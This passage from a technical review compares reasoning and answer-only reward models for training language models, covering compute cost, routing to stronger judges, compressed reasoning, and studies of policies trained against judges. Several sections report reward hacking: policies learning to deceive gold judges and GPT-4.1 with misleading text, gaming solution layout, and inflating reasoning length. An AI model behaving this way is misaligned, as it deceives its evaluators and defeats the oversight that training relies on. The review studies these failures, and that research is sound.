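These figures are only illustrative, because they assume every judgement takes a trace of the same length. Liu and colleagues found that, in practice, policy training on the same hardware took roughly six times as long with a pairwise judge as with a pointwise one.

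The length of each reasoning trace affects total computation as much as the number of judgements does. Versions of the same judge trained on shorter reasoning averaged 200 and 43 tokens per judgement. With 43-token traces, a full round robin would take about 1,200 tokens, little more than a single long judgement.

The formula leaves out the computation a judge uses to read its prompt. Reading is much faster per token than writing because the judge can process the whole prompt at once, but in a round robin it has to read each response seven times. The formula also leaves out the judge's size. A model with 70 billion parameters does about nine times as much arithmetic per token as one with 8 billion.

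### Total computation and delay

Two schemes that use the same number of tokens can take very different amounts of time. Votes don't depend on one another, so with enough hardware, eight votes take only as long as the longest of the eight traces. But the tokens within a trace must be generated one after another, so a trace twice as long takes about twice as much time, however much hardware is available.

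Tournaments differ in the same way. A knockout among eight responses takes three successive rounds, while a round robin can run all its comparisons at once. The round robin uses four times as much computation but could finish in about a third of the time.

Hardware limits how much can run in parallel. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) timed a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model as it solved competition mathematics problems on a single Nvidia H100 processor. One solution took 273 seconds and four took only 288, but 32 took 1,434, about five times as long as one.

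### Equal budgets in mathematics

Developers could also use the computation meant for the judge to generate more responses. For mathematics problems, they can then take the most common final answer, which requires no judge.

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared this majority vote with a generative verifier at equal total cost. A language model wrote S solutions to each problem. A copy of the same model, which had learned from GPT-4o's checks of other solutions, then checked each solution V times, and the solution with the highest average score won. Measured in units of one solution, the cost is

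cost = S × (1 + λV)

Here λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. The trained verifiers could write twice as much as the solver, so λ was 2. Eight solutions with four checks each take 8 × (1 + 2 × 4) = 72 units of computation, enough to generate 72 solutions without checks.

Singhi and colleagues found that, counting the computation spent on checks, the verifier needed 8 times as much computation to match the majority vote on MATH, and 128 times as much to beat the vote's best result by 3.8%. With 32 checks per solution, it matched the vote using a quarter as many solutions, so it looks like the better method only if the checks are ignored. The table includes their results for other models, most of them from 2024 and now long out of date.

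| Model | Test | Computation to match the vote | Gain over the vote's best result | Computation for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained verifier | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained verifier | AIME 2024 | 16× | nearly doubled | 256× |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained verifier | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, untrained | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, untrained | GPQA (science) | – | 2.5% | 256× |
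| QwQ-32B, untrained | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

Some of these gains are tiny in absolute terms. The science test had only 64 questions, so a gain of 2.5% amounts to fewer than two questions.

The verifier was most useful on hard problems, improving on the vote's success rate by up to 30% on the most difficult level of MATH. When most solutions to a problem are wrong, the most common answer is often wrong too, but a good verifier can still pick out a rare correct solution. Better verifiers also need less computation. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained as a verifier, it needed up to 16 times less computation to reach the same accuracy.

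A developer who uses a verifier still has to divide computation between generating solutions and checking them. Singhi and colleagues found that the best number of solutions grew in proportion to C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution to C^0.39, where C is total computation. With ten times the computation, a developer should therefore generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each about 2.5 times as often.

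A scalar verifier avoids most of this trade-off because it uses so little computation. Montgomery and colleagues trained one with 1.5 billion parameters and compared it with Heimdall, a generative verifier with 32 billion. Scoring 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem with the scalar verifier added 2% to the computation needed to write them, while checking each solution once with Heimdall added more than 150%. Heimdall took 3,424 seconds to check each solution twice, and the scalar verifier scored all 32 in 1.66 seconds.

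Voting was more accurate than the scalar verifier alone: the most common answer was correct 66.6% of the time, while the answer from the highest-scoring solution was correct 60.8% of the time. Combining the two methods worked better than either. One combination adds up the scores of all the solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. If five solutions answer 12 and score 0.3 each, while two answer 15 and score 0.9 each, then 15 wins by 1.8 to 1.5. This method was correct 68.8% of the time. A variant that averages the scores and penalizes rare answers reached 69.1%.

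With equal time, these combined methods beat Heimdall by as much as 15.3% on AIME 2025. That lead was at a budget of 13.8 minutes, which allowed Heimdall only one or two solutions to choose from. The lead was 2.8% at 15.7 minutes, and Heimdall did better with more than 22.5 minutes.

Kim and colleagues had instead found that reasoning judges did better at equal computation. The results may differ because the two studies used the scalar model's scores differently. Montgomery and colleagues also found that picking the highest-scoring solution worked poorly with many candidates, and their scalar verifier did well only when they combined it with the vote.

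### Why preferences may be different

This kind of vote doesn't work for open-ended requests. Thirty-two solutions to a mathematics problem may share a handful of final answers, but 32 poems will all be different, so there is no most common one to choose. This rules out both the low-compute method that generative verifiers had difficulty outperforming and the combined methods that depend on it. Developers have to rely on a reward model, which makes reasoning more attractive than it looks in the mathematics experiments.

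A majority vote also wouldn't be enough for GRPO, which needs a score for every response and not just one good answer.

The Skywork-Reward-V2 results suggest that for requests that are mostly a matter of taste, a well-trained scalar model may be more accurate than a reasoning reward model and use less computation.

### Reasoning only when the first verdict is uncertain

A quick verdict costs so little that a judge can always give one first and reason only if it is unsure. Wu and colleagues built Fast-Slow Thinking RM to do this with a single model. The prompt tells the judge to answer A, B or "tie", and the model calculates a probability for every possible first token. A program then computes two measures of confidence:

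answer gap = |P(A) − P(B)|

token confidence = average of −log P(token) over the 20 most probable tokens other than A and B

Token confidence is high when the judge gives almost no probability to anything except A and B. The threshold for each measure is its average over the training pairs where the quick verdict was correct, which gives 0.642 and 15.1 for the judge with 8 billion parameters. If either measure reaches its threshold, the program accepts the more probable letter. Otherwise, it adds "tie" to the prompt, and the judge writes a reasoning trace and a new verdict. The judge doesn't have to reprocess the prompt, because only one token has changed.

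Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 80% and B 20%. The answer gap is 0.60, below its threshold. If each of the 20 other tokens has a probability of one in a million, token confidence is 13.8, also below its threshold, so the judge reasons. If each has a probability of one in ten million, token confidence is 16.1 and the program accepts A.

Wu and colleagues first trained the quick verdict and then used GRPO to train the reasoning. Without the first stage, the 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy after reasoning was 1.7 to 4.8 points lower on the three tests. The table shows results for the judge trained in both stages.

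| Test | Never reasons | Always reasons | Reasons if unsure | Tokens saved | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.5% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 39.1% | 44.0% |
| RM-Bench | 80.3% | 88.2% | 87.9% | 22.3% | 35.2% |
| JudgeBench | 65.1% | 72.4% | 73.0% | 6.2% | 9.5% |
| Average | 77.6% | 84.2% | 84.3% | 22.5% | 27.1% |

The savings are relative to a judge that always reasons. They were smallest on JudgeBench, the hardest test, where the judge was confident enough to skip reasoning only 8% of the time. The skipped cases also tend to be ones that would have needed only short traces, so skipping reasoning in 36% of cases on RM-Bench saved only 22% of the tokens.

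The quick verdicts that the program accepted were right about 96% of the time. The program also caught about 96% of the quick verdicts that reasoning would have corrected. But it sent 61% of all cases on to reasoning.

A simpler rule that uses only the answer gap might be a better tradeoff. It saved an average of 41% of the tokens, and accuracy was still 84.1%. Wu and colleagues prefer using both measures because the simpler rule lowered accuracy on RM-Bench by 1.0 point, compared with 0.3 for the full rule.

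In 700 judgements on JudgeBench, reasoning corrected 180 wrong verdicts but also replaced 127 correct ones with wrong ones. Wu and colleagues calculate that accuracy would be 90.3% if the correct verdict were chosen whenever the judge was right either with or without reasoning. They conclude that there is a lot to gain from better rules for when to reason. This may be too optimistic. Two judges with these accuracies but unrelated errors would also give at least one correct verdict about 90% of the time, so the figure doesn't show that anyone could predict which verdict to trust.

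In policy training, this method would probably save more computation than time. If all 28 comparisons among eight responses ran at once, the group's results would be ready only when the slowest comparison finished. Even if the judge skipped reasoning on 39% of pairs, as it did across the three tests, almost every group would include at least one pair that needed a full reasoning trace. Wu and colleagues measured the savings only on fixed test sets, with the judge handling one case at a time.

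### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Another option is to pass difficult cases to a larger model. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 6,766 human-labelled pairs. The model takes two responses and, in one pass, outputs the strength of its preference and an uncertainty score. The score has a minimum of 1 and is higher for pairs that are less like the training data. If it exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 judges the pair instead.

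A weak preference isn't enough to trigger a call to a stronger judge. The small model's preference may be weak because people disagree about a familiar kind of question, in which case a stronger judge would add little, or because the question is unfamiliar and the small model lacks knowledge that the stronger judge has. The answer gap in Fast-Slow Thinking RM doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

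To test the uncertainty score, Xu and colleagues compared it with sending the same number of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 at random.

| Test | Share sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
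| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending 42.5% of the pairs to DeepSeek-R1 achieved 86% of the improvement from sending them all. On RM-Bench, sending a similar share achieved only 69%. The small model was weak at mathematics and code, where it scored 59.5% and 54.2% without help, so DeepSeek-R1 would also have done better on many of the pairs that the small model kept.

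Counting calls slightly overstates the savings, because DeepSeek-R1 took longer on uncertain pairs. Sending 44.1% of RM-Bench's pairs to it took 3,007 seconds when Xu and colleagues chose the pairs by uncertainty and 2,615 seconds when they chose them at random. Sending every pair took 5,642 seconds.

Xu and colleagues also used the method to train policies, with four responses per prompt. They tested the policies on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model. The policy won 28.1% of comparisons when the small model judged every pair during training. Sending the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised this to 29.8%, while sending a similar share at random gave 28.5%. These differences are small. Xu and colleagues also didn't train a policy with DeepSeek-R1 judging every pair, so the results don't show how much performance is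 lost by routing selectively.

### Compressing the reasoning

Neither of these methods saves computation on the cases that still need reasoning. LatentGRM, which Yuan and colleagues described in October 2026, reduces the computation that reasoning requires by replacing written text with internal states.

At each step, LatentGRM feeds back a weighted blend of the network's internal numerical representations of the ten most probable tokens, instead of choosing a single token. A blend can carry more information than one token, and Yuan and colleagues trained the judge to fit about eight tokens' worth of evaluation into each blend.

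They started with 35,612 written evaluations, averaging 773 tokens, and divided them into short pieces, ending each at a natural break, such as the end of a sentence, where possible. One model learned to compress the pieces into blends, and a second learned to use the blends to reconstruct the rest of the evaluation and the verdict. The second model then learned to produce the blends itself and give a verdict directly. Random noise makes the blends differ between samples, so voting still works.

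With five votes, the 8-billion-parameter LatentGRM averaged 69.0% on eight tests. A Rubric-RM judge that learned from the same evaluations but wrote out its own in full averaged 68.1%. On the four tests that Yuan and colleagues timed, LatentGRM took about one-ninth as many steps and ran 6.1 to 7.0 times faster. On RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, it reduced the total time from 540 seconds to 88.

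LatentGRM's lead in accuracy over Rubric-RM comes almost entirely from the part of RewardBench 2 that tests whether responses stay on topic. Without that part, both judges average 66.3%. On HelpSteer3's human labels, LatentGRM scored 69.6% and Rubric-RM 70.0%. The evidence therefore suggests that LatentGRM needs much less computation to reach about the same accuracy, but not that it is more accurate in general.

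An answer-only judge uses even less computation, and Yuan and colleagues trained one on the same data. The table shows their results averaged over four tests: RewardBench's two sets of chat questions and the two parts of RewardBench 2 that cover precise instructions and staying on topic.

| Judge with 8 billion parameters | One verdict | Five votes |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 69.8% | 71.8% |
| Written evaluation (Rubric-RM) | 67.4% | 72.1% |
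| Compressed evaluation (LatentGRM) | 70.4% | 73.5% |

With one vote, the answer-only judge did better than the judge that wrote out its evaluation, and almost as well as LatentGRM. Its main weakness was RewardBench's difficult chat questions, where it scored 67.4% with five votes, compared with 70.5% for Rubric-RM and 73.0% for LatentGRM. All three judges received a rubric that another model had written in advance, which probably helped the answer-only judge because part of the analysis was already done. The timings don't include the time taken to write those rubrics.

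Compression also removes the text that a developer could read to check a verdict. Yuan and colleagues trained a separate model to turn the blends back into written evaluations, and it recovered the judgement on each criterion with an F1 score of 98.9%. But that test used blends made from existing written evaluations, and the blends that LatentGRM produces itself may be harder to convert back into text.

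## What happens when a language model is trained against a reasoning judge

A judge that does well on a fixed test can still work poorly for training, because the policy can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Two studies from 2026 trained policies on both reasoning judges and answer-only judges. Reasoning judges produced better policies in the first study, but answer-only judges did in the second. Both studies used another language model, rather than people, to evaluate the policies, and the highest-scoring policies in the first study had learned to deceive that model.

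### Why static accuracy may not carry over

A test set contains responses collected in advance, but in training the responses come from the policy and change as it learns. Suppose a judge gives most responses a 6 but gives a 9 to any response with a certain flaw, and one in a thousand of the policy's responses has that flaw. The flaw would barely affect the judge's accuracy on a test set with the same share of flawed responses. In training with groups of eight, about 0.8% of groups contain the flaw at first. When one response in a group has the flaw and the other seven score 6, GRPO gives the flawed response a weight of 2.65 and the others −0.38, so the flaw becomes more common. Once 10% of responses have it, 57% of groups contain at least one flawed response, and the policy learns the flaw faster.

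Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA found that, even among scalar reward models, accuracy did not reliably predict how well the trained policy would perform. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on the scores of three scalar models and tested the resulting policies on Arena-Hard, where the original Llama model had scored 62.4%.

| Scalar reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Policy's Arena-Hard score |
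|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on English preferences | 79.9% | 73.7% | 87.0% |
| Trained on multilingual preferences | 82.4% | 69.4% | 69.8% |
| Older NVIDIA model | 70.7% | 66.9% | 80.7% |

The reward model with the best RM-Bench score produced the weakest of the three policies. JudgeBench scores predicted the best policy but ranked the other two in the wrong order. Differences between the reward models may not fully explain these results, because each policy was trained on the prompts from its own reward model's training set.

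### Using a gold judge in place of people

Measuring reward hacking directly would require people to rate the policy's responses repeatedly during training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this expense by using a large reward model's scores in place of human ratings. Its GPT-3 models are long out of date, but later studies still use this design.

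The large model, now usually called the gold judge, had 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and Gao and colleagues used these labels to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies for the smaller models' scores and tracked the gold judge's scores. The gold judge's score rose at first, then fell while the smaller model's score kept rising.

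For best-of-N, the change in the gold score followed a simple formula:

gain in gold score = d(α − βd), where d² = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Here d measures how far the selected responses are from the policy's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, choosing among 16 candidates gains 0.90. The gain peaks at 1.00 with about 147 candidates and falls to 0.66 with 60,000, the largest number that Gao and colleagues tested. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, d(α − β log d), with different values of α and β.

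Larger reward models and more preference data led to higher gold scores. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model brought no measurable benefit and had much the same effect as stopping training early. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) extended the design to a gold judge with 70 billion parameters. They derived a formula that relates the gold score to the amount of preference data used to train the smaller reward model, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments.

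If the gold judge accepts the same bad responses as the smaller reward model, the design can't detect that the policy is exploiting the smaller model, and the policy looks successful.

### Training on judges that imitate the gold judge

In March 2026, Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale compared reasoning judges with answer-only judges, using gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. This open-weight OpenAI model reasons before it answers. It rated responses to a broad mix of requests on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers then trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of these scores.

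The answer-only judges learned to predict the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning traces and scores, and then trained with GRPO on this reward:

reward = 1 − (predicted score − gold score)² / 81

A prediction that is three points off still scores 0.89, while an unreadable one scores −1. This second stage mostly taught the judges to finish their verdicts properly, and malformed outputs fell from 5–10% to less than 1%.

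Liu and colleagues then used the judges to train policies from three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. With a reasoning judge, four machines with eight Nvidia A100 processors each trained the policy, and another four ran the judge. A full run of 1,200 steps took around 120 hours, or about 7,680 processor-hours, half of them for judging.

Most policies trained on answer-only judges eventually received the top score of 9 from their own judge. Their scores from the gold judge rose for a while and then collapsed. A larger judge allowed a higher peak and delayed the collapse, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. Liu and colleagues tried adding the drift penalty at four strengths, but it helped no more than it had for Gao and colleagues.

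The gold scores of policies trained against reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Policies trained against the smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, reached a higher peak score than those trained against the answer-only judge of the same size, but their scores then declined.

### How the highest-scoring policies did it

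The late jump in scores came from misleading text in the responses, aimed at the judge. Liu and colleagues read 100 responses from a Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that the policy consistently failed to do what users had asked, yet the gold judge gave its responses high scores.

The gold judge's prompt already included a warning about responses written to manipulate the score. Liu and colleagues had added the warning after seeing such responses in early experiments. They tried several stronger warnings aimed at this trick, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

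The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. GPT-4.1 judges the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2 by comparing each response with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama policy, with only 8 billion parameters, scored 89.6% on this part, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and behind only o3 among the established models. It scored 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts.

A second Llama policy, trained on a pairwise reasoning judge, did better still. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to o3's 92.4% and 86.8%. It also relied on deception. Liu and colleagues ran this test on a small scale because pairwise judging takes more time.

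Policies trained against the reasoning judges therefore still hacked the reward, though the reasoning probably changed which judges they could fool. A small judge that has learned to reason like the gold judge is likely to share its weaknesses, so a response that deceives one will often deceive the other. An answer-only judge may have different weaknesses, and a policy that exploits those gets a low gold score and counts as a failure. If this is right, the final gold scores can't show which kind of judge would train a better policy by human standards.

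### Longer reasoning, rubrics and the gold judge's traces

Liu and colleagues also varied how much the judges reasoned. They had the gold judge write reasoning traces at low, medium and high effort, and trained a separate 8-billion-parameter judge on each set. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge as Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100. On this scale, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 100 means perfect agreement, so the figures are not percentages of correct verdicts.

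| Reasoning effort | Average tokens | Agreement with gold judge | Policies trained on the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 | Most reward hacking |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 | Higher gold scores, especially for Qwen2.5 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 | Highest gold scores on average |

Policies trained against judges that reasoned more got higher gold scores, although the low-effort judge also had about a quarter less training data. The highest gold scores came partly from deception, so the table is better evidence that longer reasoning makes a judge more like the gold judge than that it makes the policy more helpful.

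Policies still exploited the reasoning judges that Liu and colleagues trained with GRPO but without the gold judge's traces, just as they had exploited answer-only judges. This was hard to predict from the judges' static scores. The 4-billion-parameter judge had an agreement of 85.1, compared with 85.9 for the judge of the same size that had learned from the traces.

Rubrics didn't prevent reward hacking either. The gold judge wrote evaluation criteria for each request, and a 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge used them both during its own training and when training policies. The rubrics raised its agreement from 87.8 to 89.7, slightly higher than that of the best reasoning judge, but did not stop its policies from reward hacking. Training against an untrained Qwen3-4B that reasoned before scoring also worked poorly. The policies soon received higher scores from it, but their gold scores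 improved very little.

Across these experiments, a judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test was a poor predictor of training results. Training against a judge with an agreement score of 89.7 led to collapse, while training against one with a score of 85.9 led to high gold scores. Whether a judge had learned from the gold judge's reasoning was a better predictor, which fits the idea that the successful judges shared the gold judge's weaknesses.

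### When answer-only judges trained the better policy

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov found the opposite in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026). They trained policies to write short stories. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that gave verdicts without reasoning. It learned from 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, where the story with more votes counted as the better one, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

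Raychev and colleagues then had the gold judge relabel other pairs of Reddit stories and used these to train smaller Qwen3 judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The answer-only judges learned by imitating the gold verdicts, while the reasoning judges learned through GRPO, with a reward for reaching the gold verdict. At every size, the reasoning judges were more accurate on the fixed test.

To train the policies, the researchers used online direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without converting them into scores. The policy writes two stories for each prompt, and the judge compares them in both orders. If the verdicts cancel out, the program discards the pair. Otherwise, the update makes the preferred story more likely relative to the other one. The loss for a pair is

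−log sigmoid(βΔ)

where Δ measures how far the policy has shifted towards the preferred story since training began, and β controls how strongly the method holds the policy near its starting point. This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss for reward models.

Raychev and colleagues regularly saved stories from each policy and had the gold judge compare them to give each policy an Elo rating at each stage. The table shows how much higher the best rating was with an answer-only judge than with a reasoning judge of the same size.

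| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of answer-only judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The policy trained against the answer-only judge was rated higher in seven of the eight settings, and in five of them the interval for its lead excludes zero. Its average lead of 126 points corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. The intervals cover only the uncertainty from the sample of comparisons, and repeating the training could change the results by more than that.

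Policies trained on reasoning judges also lost more points after their best point, an average of 130 by the end, compared with 60 for those trained on answer-only judges. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a reasoning judge of the same size, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

A more accurate version of the same judge could also produce a worse policy. Raychev and colleagues saved the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version saved after 250 steps produced a better policy than the one saved after 300 steps, even though it matched 79.2% of gold labels and the later version matched 82.3%. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that a developer should test several versions of a judge in short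 training runs rather than choose one by static accuracy alone.

Raychev and colleagues offer a possible explanation based on the DPO loss. A wrong verdict changes the policy's update by an amount that depends on the pair, so two judges with the same error rate can push the policy in different directions. Judges also leave different pairs undecided, so the policy learns from different pairs. The researchers couldn't measure how much either effect contributed.

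Making the judge larger helped more consistently than adding reasoning. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge led to the highest gold rating, so it can be worth using a judge larger than the policy. For reasoning judges, the gains from size levelled off, and the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

### Doubts about the story-writing result

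The higher gold ratings may not mean better stories. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only run began with the same line. A judge that is given two stories at a time can't detect that nearly all the others have the same opening. Repeated lines were also more common in these stories than in those from the matching reasoning run.

Raychev and colleagues checked the result with a different judge, Qwen3-235B, on 80 pairs of stories from two of the settings. It preferred the story from the policy trained on the answer-only judge in 42 pairs, or 52.5% (95% interval 41.7% to 63.1%). The researchers call this inconclusive, but based on the gold ratings for the same settings, that policy should have won about 60 of the 80. Elo ratings don't predict individual match-ups exactly, and the second judge had different instructions. Even so, most of the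 advantage the policy had under the gold judge seems to have disappeared.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in so many ways that they don't directly contradict each other.

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gold judge | gpt-oss-120b, with reasoning | Qwen3-32B, answer-only |
| Judges that did better | Reasoning | Answer-only |
| How the reasoning judges learned | Gold judge's traces, then GRPO | GRPO only |
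| Requests | Broad mix | Short stories |
| Policy training | GRPO, mostly on single scores | Online DPO, on comparisons |
| Length of training | Up to 1,200 steps | About 460 steps |

Reasoning judges did better in the study where the gold judge reasoned, and answer-only judges did better in the study where it didn't. Matching the gold judge's format may help because judges of the same kind tend to make the same mistakes, and the gold judge can't penalize a policy for exploiting mistakes it shares. This is an inference from two studies, neither of which tested it by changing only the gold judge's format. Raychev and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their own result, that on unfamiliar stories the gold judge and the answer-only judges may both fall back on preferences they had before training. Their check with Qwen3-235B doesn't settle this, because that judge also answered without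 reasoning.

The training methods could explain much of the difference, even if format had no effect. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with GRPO alone, and reasoning judges trained that way also failed in the Meta and Yale study. Raychev and colleagues couldn't have used their gold judge's reasoning traces, because it didn't write any. They did train a 4-billion-parameter judge to imitate traces from an ordinary Qwen3-32B, but it matched only 64.7% of gold labels, compared with 83.2% after GRPO.

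The type of request may matter too. Reasoning can help a judge check whether a response followed instructions, but may help little in comparing two stories. The length of training also differed. In the Meta and Yale study, gold scores jumped after at least 700 steps, while Raychev and colleagues' main results stop at about 460. Steps in the two studies aren't the same size, so it's unclear whether a longer story-writing run would have led to similar deception.

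Neither study asked people to rate the policies' responses. The Reddit votes reflect human choices, but they are for stories that people wrote before the experiment began. The most direct way to find out which judges produced better policies would have been to ask people to rate responses from both kinds of policy at several stages of training.

### Gains on questions with known answers

Tests with checkable answers avoid one of these problems, since a policy can't score higher by making a wrong answer persuasive. In one such test, *Reward Reasoning Model* used RRM-32B as the judge to train a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on questions, without giving either model the answers. During training with Elo ratings as rewards, the policy's accuracy rose steadily on both GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects.

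This shows that a policy can learn to answer questions correctly from a reasoning judge. The experiment leaves open whether the reasoning was necessary, because it didn't include a policy trained on DirectJudge, the answer-only version of the same judge.

*Reward Reasoning Model* also used its judges to label 80,000 pairs of responses and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the labels with DPO. The model's Arena-Hard score rose from 18.3% to 53.8% with labels from RRM-7B, 55.4% with labels from RRM-32B, and 51.9% with labels from GPT-4o. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on using an RRM, and the confidence intervals for RRM-32B and GPT-4o overlap. The pairs were fixed in advance, so the policy couldn't try new responses and find ones the judge would wrongly accept.

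*ScalePRM* (2025) trained policies on a judge that reasons about each step of a mathematics solution. The judge had learned from artificial data, without known answers. The resulting policy did better on competition mathematics than one rewarded for matching the known answers. But the researchers first had to restrict the format and add penalties to deal with several kinds of reward hacking, in which policies changed the layout or content of their solutions in ways that raised the score without improving the mathematics. Policies can therefore exploit a judge even in mathematics, though the problem is easier to notice there.

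### Better reasons as well as better verdicts

A judge may be harder to exploit if its verdicts rest on sound reasons. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team tested this with the two judges they had trained on HelpSteer3, one rewarded only for correct verdicts and the other also for giving reasons that matched the annotators'. They used each judge to train a separate policy from the same starting model.

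| Judge used in training | Arena-Hard-V2, hard prompts | Arena-Hard-V2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.6% | 41.1% |
| Rewarded for verdicts only | 19.1% | 62.0% |
| Rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 21.2% | 69.1% |

Training against the second judge produced the better policy. Its lead was clear on creative writing, but the confidence intervals overlapped on hard prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute the lead to requirements that are easy to overlook in creative requests, such as a word limit, which a judge that doesn't produce good reasons may fail to check. The second judge's verdicts were also more accurate, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of better reasons from that of better verdicts.

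The choice of test is also a concern, because the deceptive Llama policy scored almost 90% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2. Nothing suggests that Wang and colleagues' policies used deception, but a high score on this benchmark no longer rules it out.

### What AI companies report

AI companies have begun to use generative reward models in their main training runs despite the extra computation. In May 2025, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA estimated that a generative reward model needs more than 100 times as much computation per judgement as a scalar one. They called it "much less practical" for training policies and used only scalar models to train their own. By December, NVIDIA was training Nemotron 3 Nano with a generative reward model. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, published in March 2026, it used a judge built on Qwen3-235B that reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two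 responses before scoring them.

NVIDIA reports in *Nemotron 3 Nano* that the policy's outputs grew rapidly longer during training, mostly because it reasoned for longer before the final answer. The judge couldn't have caught this because it was given only the final answer. NVIDIA doesn't consider this reward hacking, since the policy was using more computation to produce answers that scored higher, but most of the requests didn't need so much reasoning. NVIDIA added an adjustment that favours the shorter responses in each group, and kept it for Nemotron-Cascade 2.

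Other companies limit how much depends on the judge's opinion. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), from the online retailer Shopee, describes an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that helped train a much larger model. When a reference answer was available, the larger model received a reward of 1 if the judge considered its response at least as good as the reference, and 0 otherwise. Shopee trained the judge first and kept it fixed while training the larger model.

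*GLM-5* (2026), about a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes combining fixed rules, generative reward models and outcome reward models, which score the finished response. It says the outcome models are efficient and consistent but more open to reward hacking. The rules are precise but cover only what a program can check.

In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a language model learns to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions. A judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and for some of the data a program also checks whether the prediction is correct. The researchers combine the judge's reward with the program's in a ratio of nine to one, and report that even this small share of checked results reduces reward hacking.

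Providing hardware for the judge has become an engineering problem. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (October 2026) treats judging as a third demanding stage of training, alongside generating responses and updating the policy. In one of its test cases, the judge has 30 billion parameters and the policy has 7 billion, although the judge uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. Developers have to divide their processors among the three stages, and a poor division leaves some processors underused while others finish.
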